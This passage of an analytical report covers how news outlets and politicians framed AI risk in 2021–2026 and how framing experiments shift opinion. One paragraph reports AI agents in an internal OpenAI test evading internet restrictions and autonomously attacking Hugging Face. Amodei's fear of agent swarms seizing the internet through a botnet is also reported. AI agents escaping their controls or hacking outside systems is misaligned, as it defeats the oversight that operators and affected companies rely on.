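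The discrimination category has a similar problem. It appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-biased American outlets and 24.9% from left-biased ones, but the examples from right-biased outlets were complaints that chatbots were unfair to conservatives, while those from left-biased outlets were about software denying mortgages to people of colour. The right-biased group was also small, at about 460 articles.

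When total coverage of AI grows quickly, alarming headlines can seem to dominate it even if their share stays small and constant. In ten European and American newspapers, headlines about AI rose from 273 in the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to 1,409 in the six months after. If 3% had been about killer robots in both periods, their number would have risen from 8 to 42. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically tracks reports of actual harm, AI incidents are also getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A follow-up paper, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), found that attention also shifts between themes such as child safety, cyberattacks and health.

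### Hype, disappointment and drama

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is a closer study of a smaller sample of 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, all with AI in the title or first paragraph. The paper came out in January 2026, but the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, and generally agreed closely. They recorded which benefits and harms of AI an article mentioned, and whether benefits or harms dominated. They counted a possible harm the same as a certain one, unless the article called it unlikely. An article saying that AI might kill everyone would therefore count as mentioning a harm, but one that raised the idea only to reject it would not. This made the method much better at detecting warnings than dismissals.

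Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The most common criticism, in 53% of articles, was that AI had technical shortcomings. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared, and journalists who used them tended to criticize them as unrealistic. When these newspapers touched on the dispute, they mostly leaned towards dismissing concerns about superintelligence.

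A Washington Post columnist wrote in June 2022 that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but disappointment was more common than alarm or excitement. The New York Times, for example, described IBM's Watson, a system once expected to transform medicine, as a lesson in the dangers of hype.

Vicsek and colleagues call the coverage cautious, which is true of its claims about the future. But it was mildly favourable to AI itself, with benefits dominating in 46% of articles and costs in 37%. That result depends on The Wall Street Journal, which published almost half the articles in the sample and was by far the most positive. In the other two newspapers combined, costs dominated in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%.

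João Magalhães and Rik Smit reached a related conclusion after studying The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes their study. They think "hype" is too simple a description and propose "mediated technological drama" instead, in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part in the story as well as reporting it. In all three papers, they found a recurring assumption that AI will change everything whatever people do, though nobody knows how.

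They also found that all three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Warnings of catastrophe had clearly reached these newspapers by 2023, but the summary doesn't give the frequency of each theme, so it's unclear how common the warnings were. Magalhães criticizes the assumption that AI is inevitable for serving large technology companies, and thinks journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI. His criticism applies to some warnings as well as to sales talk, since readers who believe superintelligence is coming regardless have little reason to support a ban.

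### Who is quoted

Older research found that the AI industry drove news coverage of AI. Nielsen describes a 2018 study of British news by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. People from industry made up 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as academics. Researchers in Canada found that journalists covered AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics.

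The American articles from 2021–2022 had a similar mix. Vicsek and colleagues reported that about 75% quoted someone from a company, 64% an expert or researcher who didn't work for one, 17% a politician or official, and 4% an activist. They also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the product discussed, and counted university researchers as having one if they were working on the product themselves.

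| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Benefits dominated | Costs dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This doesn't prove that the choice of sources changed the tone, because an article's subject may explain both. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, and one investigating a wrongful arrest will call the victim's lawyer. But journalists could still emphasize costs when they quoted only people with a stake, as they did in 38% of such articles in The New York Times and 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

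The most recent figures come from *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report by CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public relations departments. The report covers 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. In its chart of commentators, chief executives made up 30%, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22%, academics 14% and unions 1%. The report's summary puts chief executives at "almost half", so their exact share is doubtful, but business leaders were the largest group by either figure.

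Articles quoting chief executives were the most positive, but this does not mean that the optimistic side gets the most space. Among the ten most prominent technology chief executives, 75% of the attention went to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, all of whom have publicly warned that AI could cause catastrophe. In 2018, a journalist who relied on industry sources would mostly have heard about benefits. By 2026, a journalist who did the same could end up writing about either productivity or extinction.

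These figures don't show who speaks in coverage specifically about extinction. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) examined who promotes the idea of existential risk in British news and whose views are missing. The articles came from significant moments in the debate, a sample that suits a close reading of the language but can't establish how often each group is quoted.

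### The "AI anxiety" index

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) tried to measure "AI anxiety" rather than positive or negative tone. They define it as the unease a text conveys when it presents AI as a kind of alien that is opaque, independent and beyond human responsibility. They built an index of it in five steps.

1. They collected 1,682 headlines about AI from June 2022 to May 2023, covering six months on each side of ChatGPT's release. The headlines came from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany.
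2. They turned features of each headline into numbers. Software checked whether AI was the grammatical subject, for example, and counted question marks, pronouns and words about the future or uncertainty. It also counted named people, places and organizations, on the theory that concrete names make a headline less unsettling. GPT-4o checked whether the headline showed AI dehumanizing people, escaping their control, making them obsolete, or serving as a tool for harm such as discrimination or theft.
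3. They dropped five features to make the rest more consistent with one another, which left nine. They then standardized each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a count of pronouns and a readability score were on the same footing.
4. They applied principal component analysis, a method for summarizing many measurements in a few. It calculates a weighted sum of the standardized features, *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₉*z*₉, and chooses the weights (whose squares must add up to 1) so that the sum varies as much as possible from headline to headline. This is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They kept three.
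5. They added each headline's three component scores together and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

If headlines with AI as the subject also tend to use verbs that normally describe people, as in "AI dreams up a recipe", the two features will get similar weights in the same component. A headline with both features will score high on that component.

After ChatGPT's release, the average index rose by 10.59%. It fell by 6.82% in national papers but rose by 61.41% in regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms suddenly had to cover a subject they knew little about. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional paper that had written about AI regularly before ChatGPT, had the lowest index, partly because many of its headlines named local people and places.

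The rise in the regional papers is probably less dramatic than it looks. Four of the five rose by between 16% and 59%, less than the group as a whole. The fifth, Ouest France, published too few headlines to make much difference. The group probably rose more because each paper's share of the headlines changed. The Manchester Evening News, which had the highest index of all ten papers, published 27 times as many AI headlines as before, while La Voz de Galicia only doubled its output. This shift would have raised the regional average even if no newspaper had changed its style.

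Percentages are also misleading on such a scale, because its zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 1.0 to 1.6 is a 60% increase, but the same change in style would be a 20% increase if it were scored as a rise from 3.0 to 3.6.

A more basic problem is that principal component analysis finds features that vary together, whether or not they make anyone anxious, and no readers rated the headlines. The nine features were also rather weakly related, with a reliability score of 0.587, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. The count of names tended to fall as the others rose, but Sanguinetti and Palomo kept it.

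Two invented headlines show how a story about cancer detection could score higher than one about human extinction. "Could AI spot your cancer before your doctor does?" would probably score high because it has AI as its subject, a question mark, two pronouns, a hint of uncertainty and no names. "Hinton tells Senate in Washington of extinction risk" has three names and none of those features, so it could easily score lower. The check for negative scenarios would help only a little, because it is one feature among many and treats theft and human extinction alike.

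In the published peer-review record, one reviewer asked why headlines alone were enough. Sanguinetti and Palomo replied that clickbait and human-like descriptions of AI are most common in headlines. This is a good reason to study headlines, but it also means that the results may exaggerate the anxiety in the articles themselves. The other reviewer asked how Sanguinetti and Palomo had checked GPT-4o's coding. They had compared it with other software and hand-coded the headlines on which the methods disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that all the methods shared.

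The index therefore measures a certain style of headline better than it measures fear. It can't show how much of the press warns of catastrophe, and finding out whether such headlines affect readers would require experiments.

### Has coverage become more negative?

Earlier reviews found mostly favourable coverage of AI. Nielsen cites one by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who examined 30 published studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". According to Vicsek and colleagues, some studies of coverage after ChatGPT's release found more emphasis on risks than before, while another found that positive coverage still dominated.

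Part of the difference comes from method. Coverage grew so much after ChatGPT that most researchers analysed only headlines or parts of articles, whereas Vicsek and colleagues had whole articles coded by hand. If headlines are more alarming than the articles under them, a switch to headlines would make coverage seem more alarming even if the articles themselves had not changed.

The best evidence of a real change comes from studies that applied the same method to two periods. Sanguinetti and Palomo also ran ordinary tone analysis on their headlines and found that negative ones became more common after ChatGPT's release and positive ones less common, though positive ones were still in the majority of the two. Sanchis reports a larger, more recent shift, with the share of positive articles falling from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026 and the negative share rising from 13% to 28%.

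Comparing figures from different studies is much riskier. Drawbacks dominated in 37% of the 2021–2022 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, while Sanchis classified 13% of the 2025 articles as negative. The gap probably arises because three American dailies are more critical than 500 outlets around the world, and because the two teams classified articles by different rules. It is less likely that coverage became much more positive after ChatGPT, since Sanguinetti and Palomo found the opposite. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found 47% of articles positive, but its 498 hand-coded articles were all about AI in companies, a subject that lends itself to positive coverage.

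The shift in 2026 also had little to do with superintelligence. Sanchis attributes it to cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and the military use of AI. CARMA tracked 16 storylines, including "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control", and neither was among the four most common. The most common was AI as a "productivity miracle". Worry about losing human oversight was more prominent in 2025. CARMA's clients want to know how to talk about AI without damaging their reputations, which may influence what the company tracks. But it has no obvious reason to hide stories about extinction.

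There is good evidence that news about AI became more negative after ChatGPT's release and again in 2026. There is much less evidence that the share of coverage about extinction grew. Vicsek and colleagues think it did after ChatGPT's release, which is plausible given the open letters of 2023, but neither of the before-and-after comparisons measured that share separately.

### Coverage since September 2026

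All these counts end before the resignation and warnings of September 2026. No content analysis of the coverage since then seems to have been published yet, so descriptions of it rest on impressions.

The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says that "scarcely a single news website or cable show" had failed to cover the story of AI doom. If that was even roughly right, the old figure of about 3% is out of date for those weeks. But the column itself says AI will not wipe out humanity, and it quotes Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at Rand, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies". A major newspaper was therefore publishing dismissals as well as warnings.

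The Russian newspaper Kommersant reviewed foreign commentary in mid-September. Its headline, *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»* ("Huge teams with giant budgets are working on the destruction of humanity"), quoted a commentator in Der Spiegel who thought the line might be exaggerated. The commentator also wrote that the warnings would have looked like publicity through fear six months earlier, but that illegal hacking by AI agents had changed the situation. The Wall Street Journal treated the employees' alarm as evidence that the risks could be colossal. A writer in The Times of London was suspicious of warnings from multimillionaires, but worried that researchers understand less and less of how their systems work. Kommersant's editors concluded that commentators agreed there was a problem but disagreed about motives. However, the editors had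 picked a handful of striking articles and missed critics who denied there was a problem.

One of those critics, Bode (2026), accused the American press in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. None of the three commentators above claimed that software had human-level awareness, though Der Spiegel's came close by writing that the genie seemed to have its own idea of its tasks. Researchers could test Bode's accusation by counting articles that endorse a warning separately from those that only report it, and claims about consciousness separately from claims about control.

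Linehan (2026), the Irish Times' media columnist, complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of AI risk left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Counting articles would not settle that complaint, because a newspaper can quote both sides equally often without helping readers judge which is right.

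## How company heads and politicians used both framings in autumn 2026

In September 2026, a researcher warned about advanced AI in a resignation post. Within two weeks, company heads had responded with a plan for slowing down, politicians had made the warning into a joke about robots, and the US president had brought it up in a speech at the United Nations.

### From a break-in to a resignation

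Many people found the warning credible because of an incident in July. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, coordinating with one another without human direction, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" but stressed that the test conditions differed from those of its normal products.

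Alarm inside the industry was already widespread before one resignation made it famous. In July, thousands of people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other firms signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to get involved in regulating AI (Financial Express, *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’*, 2026).

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, after three years working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) there and at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces posts in which he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also suggested why they keep building it. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart. Those at Anthropic had, in his view, but they believed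 nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first.

The announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff there must stay six before they own any of their shares, so he gave up a potentially valuable stake as well as his job. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried about the shortcuts that companies would take as the pressure grew. His charge of irresponsibility therefore rests mainly on the idea that joining the race is itself irresponsible.

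Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he considered the risk from existing models low, and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Hubinger's estimate covers the period to 2036, whereas Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away. It is also only one colleague's estimate, so it doesn't confirm what Coxon reported about the others.

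Two weeks later, Walker (2026) wrote in the Axios report *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* that a researcher had "quipped" that there is a greater than 10% chance AI destroys humanity. Walker left out the time limit and the reassurance about existing models, and presented a serious estimate as a quip. The same day, the president described the people giving the warning as saying that AI "is going to kill us all" and that "robots are going to attack us". Coxon and Hubinger had written "could", and their posts did not mention robots. Each retelling removed qualifications, which made the warning easier to ridicule.

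### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down (Amodei, 2026). He begins with the benefits of AI, writing that it could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He turns to the dangers only after this. Andreessen uses the same promise of cures to argue that delay causes deaths.

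Amodei's first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. His second is the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not treat the attack as OpenAI's failure alone, since milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

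A botnet on that scale would be catastrophic but would not cause extinction. The essay's claim is therefore easier to defend than Coxon's post and can be checked sooner. If no swarm comes close to such an attack by September 2027, either Amodei was too pessimistic about the timing or the industry improved its safeguards, and a critic would find it hard to rule out the second explanation.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let independent outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to verify what it promised. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic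 governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He also says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive, manipulate or hack to any serious degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares it to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk, because current models show many of the faults that researchers need to fix. This is a better argument for delay than the one in the 2023 letter, since it gives the delay a purpose. But it depends on alignment researchers making that much progress in a year or two, which looks optimistic given Hubinger's admission that there is no plan.

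Amodei's rivals backed him within days, though not all supported the same measures. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman accepted the idea of evaluators for OpenAI too. Elon Musk endorsed the call but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's proposal does little to address Amodei's first worry, because a company that keeps its best model private can still use it to build a better one.

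A day before the essay appeared, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down but that competitors might not want to coordinate, according to Devor in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Getting competitors to coordinate is the main obstacle, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff and barely changes the overall risk. Each company may therefore keep racing even if it would prefer a general slowdown. Evaluators would help, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can verify that its rivals are slowing down too.

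Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which revived the suspicion that such warnings are marketing. If the essay was meant as marketing, it did not work at first, because AI shares fell worldwide on the Monday after it appeared.

### "Hoax"

President Trump answered that same Monday, 14 September, in a series of social media posts. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs. Later that day he telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking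 over".

His dismissal was optimistic. He expected AI to be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He gave no technical reason for thinking that people will stay in control, and in the posts that ABC News and The New Republic quote, he addressed neither the speed of progress nor the July attack. But he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its models, which someone who believes that AI needs no guardrails would have little reason to do.

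Basu (2026) observes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump recast a long technical argument in the language he uses for all his quarrels. He grouped the AI warnings with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. David Sacks had already encouraged this view by blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts had also suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" timed for the elections.

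Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President JD Vance said he, too, felt a "bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them. It is fair to wonder about this, but it doesn't support the charge of a hoax, because people who ask for rules that would ruin them probably believe what they are saying. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of wanting rules because they would hurt its competitors. That would at least be a motive, but only if the rules were good for Anthropic, so his accusation and Trump's can't both be right about the same rules.

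Trump and Huang also had financial interests at stake. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells AI chips and would sell fewer if AI development slowed. The New Republic, a magazine hostile to Trump, reports that his financial disclosures show purchases of millions of dollars' worth of technology shares, including Nvidia's.

### The comparison with climate change

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump argued that the "very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now predicting that AI would kill everyone.

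Trump was wrong about both the people and the prediction. The 12 years probably go back to a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that emissions would have to fall by about 45% by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. The panel did not predict that everyone would be dead by then. Few of the people who wrote the report work on AI, and the best-known AI warnings of that month came from employees and heads of AI companies. Trump also said that the planet had been cooling, but it has warmed.

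The comparison may also make listeners who accept climate science more worried about AI, because it likens AI researchers to scientists whose main finding was correct. It reassures only people who already think climate change is a hoax, who in the United States are mostly Republicans. So although the speech was addressed to the world, the comparison probably did more to show American voters which party was on which side of the AI argument than to reassure the wider audience.

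Trump also used some of the dramatic language of the warnings. Walker says he presented the race with China as an existential competition that America must win. A week later, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. The stakes he describes are almost as high as those in Coxon's account, but for him the disaster is losing the race.

### What the new name does to an old word

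In the same speech, Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The previous weekend, he had asked his followers to vote on names. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns* reports that "Supreme Intelligence" was dropped because of its association with the Supreme Court, which left "Superior" and "Extreme", neither of which he chose.

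The formal order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 29 September. According to a White House fact sheet cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the name conveys what today's systems can really do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, describes the order as an attempt to improve the public image of a technology that people blame for high electricity prices and lost jobs.

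The executive order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, although the word already meant a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An email filter that predicts which messages are junk meets this definition, for example.

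Familiar sentences now change their meaning depending on who reads them.

| Sentence | In the older sense | In the order's sense |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody has built superintelligence" | A claim about how far AI has come, which most researchers would accept | False, since agencies have used it for years |
| "Governments should prohibit superintelligence until it is safe" | A ban on a kind of machine that does not exist yet | A ban on email filters and medical software |
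| "We will only encourage super intelligence" (Trump at the United Nations) | A promise to help build machines that surpass people | Support for the AI industry in general |

The new term makes both positions harder to state clearly. A person who says that superintelligence could kill everyone now seems to be talking about America.gov, the government's new information site, which runs on models from Google and xAI and which the White House described using the term. The sceptics' claim that "superintelligence is not coming" becomes plainly untrue. The new name was supposed to make people more comfortable with AI, but it could backfire by implying that machines are already superior, which is what people who warn of catastrophe say will be dangerous.

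Walker could not establish whether Trump meant to invoke the older concept, and the White House did not answer her question. The order mixes the two senses. Its opening describes frontier systems that herald a new era, but its definition covers everything previously called AI.

The practical effect has been small so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and puts no obligation on private companies. But Trump posted on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The order gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress could adopt one, and the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public. A new definition that covered only systems that surpass people would bring the law back towards the older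 meaning.

### An accord, and a softer tone

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord calls on companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

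1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

Two weeks earlier, Trump had written that AI needed no guardrail except himself. The accord is compatible with his claim that an AI takeover is a hoax, because someone can believe that and still not want agents breaking into other companies. But it treats alignment as something to monitor, and its wording about hacking addresses what had happened in July.

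The accord gave Amodei part of what he wanted. Its outside auditor resembles his embedded evaluator, though the accord does not promise access like an employee's, and it contains nothing about the pace of development. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Nobody can enforce the accord until that happens. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

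Huang, who thinks the alarm is exaggerated, and Amodei, who had just called for a slowdown, could both sign the accord because it takes no position on how dangerous AI is. The 2023 extinction statement was similarly vague, which is why so many people signed it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

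A voluntary accord may still have some legal force. Arnold & Porter warns that regulators could accuse a signatory of deceiving the public if it ignores its commitments, and that courts may come to expect the four layers of any careful company, whether or not it signed.

Trump's tone continued to soften. On 19 September he had announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force of his first term. By 4 October it had become the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI has "bad elements" that need careful management, "we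 oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

He had moved from denying that there was a problem to admitting one that companies and his own officials could handle. His position on binding rules barely changed, although his adjectives suggested that he had switched sides.

Amodei, by contrast, began calling for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he does not accept Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban.

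The second essay also treats probability differently from Hubinger's post. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on what companies and governments do. He had earlier given a probability himself. That is compatible with his argument, since a probability can describe what will happen if people carry on as they are. But his new emphasis suits a company that wants to keep building AI, because it presents the danger as something careful builders can reduce.

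### How Beijing read the plan

The third step of Amodei's plan depends on China, and the first reaction from there was hostile. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The essay also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but a newsletter is weak evidence of what a head of state said. The newspaper's language is better evidence of how Chinese officials wanted people to see the plan than of what they privately thought.

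Trump thought the slowdown in the plan would hand the lead to China, while the Global Times thought it would keep China behind. The effect depends largely on a part of the plan that received less attention, the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. If American companies slow down and China does not, China will catch up unless something holds it back. Amodei therefore wants to seek cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. From Beijing, that looks a lot like containment, even if his fear of losing control is sincere.

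Neither government's hostility ruled out more modest cooperation. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump gave no details. These accounts include no commitment by either country to slow down.

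### Does the split follow party lines?

Elected politicians were partly divided by party over AI regulation. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) reports that many Democrats support stronger rules, while Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that lawmakers sometimes respond with too many rules. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Democrats wrote two of them, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, had one Republican backer. None had become law.

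Outside Congress the pattern is less clear. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, took part in the same event as Steve Bannon, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's statement a year before. They have little in common except a distrust of very rich technology executives, but that may be enough to unite them on this issue. People can want to restrain AI companies because they fear superintelligence could kill everyone or take people's jobs, or because they think a few men in California should not decide such things for everybody else.

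The president's allies were also divided. Musk, Altman and Amodei asked for more oversight, while Huang and Sacks thought the alarm was excessive. All five had access to the White House, and Altman met Trump at the Republican convention in Dallas the week before the "hoax" posts. Trump's advisers had warned him that distrust of AI could lose Republicans votes in November, and in polls from those weeks large majorities favoured stricter rules.

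Because Trump put AI risk on his list of hoaxes, Republican politicians who are worried about it may look disloyal if they say so. Something similar happened with climate change, on which American voters divided after their parties' leaders did. But Trump signed an accord on AI risk within two weeks of calling it a hoax, which makes it easier for worried Republicans to speak up than his posts alone would have.

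## How reading about AI's risks or benefits changes opinions

In most experiments, people who read about AI's dangers become more worried than people who read about its benefits. The changes are usually small, and researchers have nearly always measured them within minutes of the reading.

Most of these experiments compare a message about AI's risks with one about its benefits. But a message can praise AI without dismissing the risk from superintelligence, and the risks described are often lost jobs or surveillance rather than extinction. The experiments therefore provide less evidence about the dispute over superintelligence than one might expect from their number.

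### From a sentence to an article

The shortest messages had very little effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested two sentences on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. After a definition of AI, some participants read that it can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI. The researchers reverse-scored the answer about a ban and averaged the three answers into a scale from 0 to 4.

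Support averaged 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.41 after the danger sentence and 2.50 with neither. Only the difference between the two sentences was statistically significant, so the survey did not show that either one changed support compared with reading neither. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT, when the end of humanity may have sounded like science fiction to many people. The danger sentence might have a larger effect today, or a smaller one if people have grown tired of hearing it.

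Some participants also saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, of two friendly-looking robots, or of murderous AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures by themselves made no clear difference. But support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the progress sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film AIs with the danger sentence.

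Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest of 16 combinations with about 120 people in each, so that gap of 0.48 is less impressive than it looks. The pairing probably does matter, since the highest and lowest were the two combinations one would predict. If so, the film pictures seem to have strengthened the warning, contrary to critics who expect a comparison with *The Terminator* to make it look silly.

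Longer messages had larger effects. In May 2024, another American team gave people mock news articles of just over 400 words. One described how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described how it would harm them. The first said AI would tailor lessons to each pupil, while the second said students might never learn to write. After exclusions, the sample included 829 people who read about benefits, 877 who read about risks and 1,330 who read only a definition of AI. The table shows how the first two groups differed from the third on scales from 1 to 7.

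| Question | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is it important for the federal government to regulate AI? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |
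| Does science solve problems rather than create new ones? | No significant change | −0.22 |

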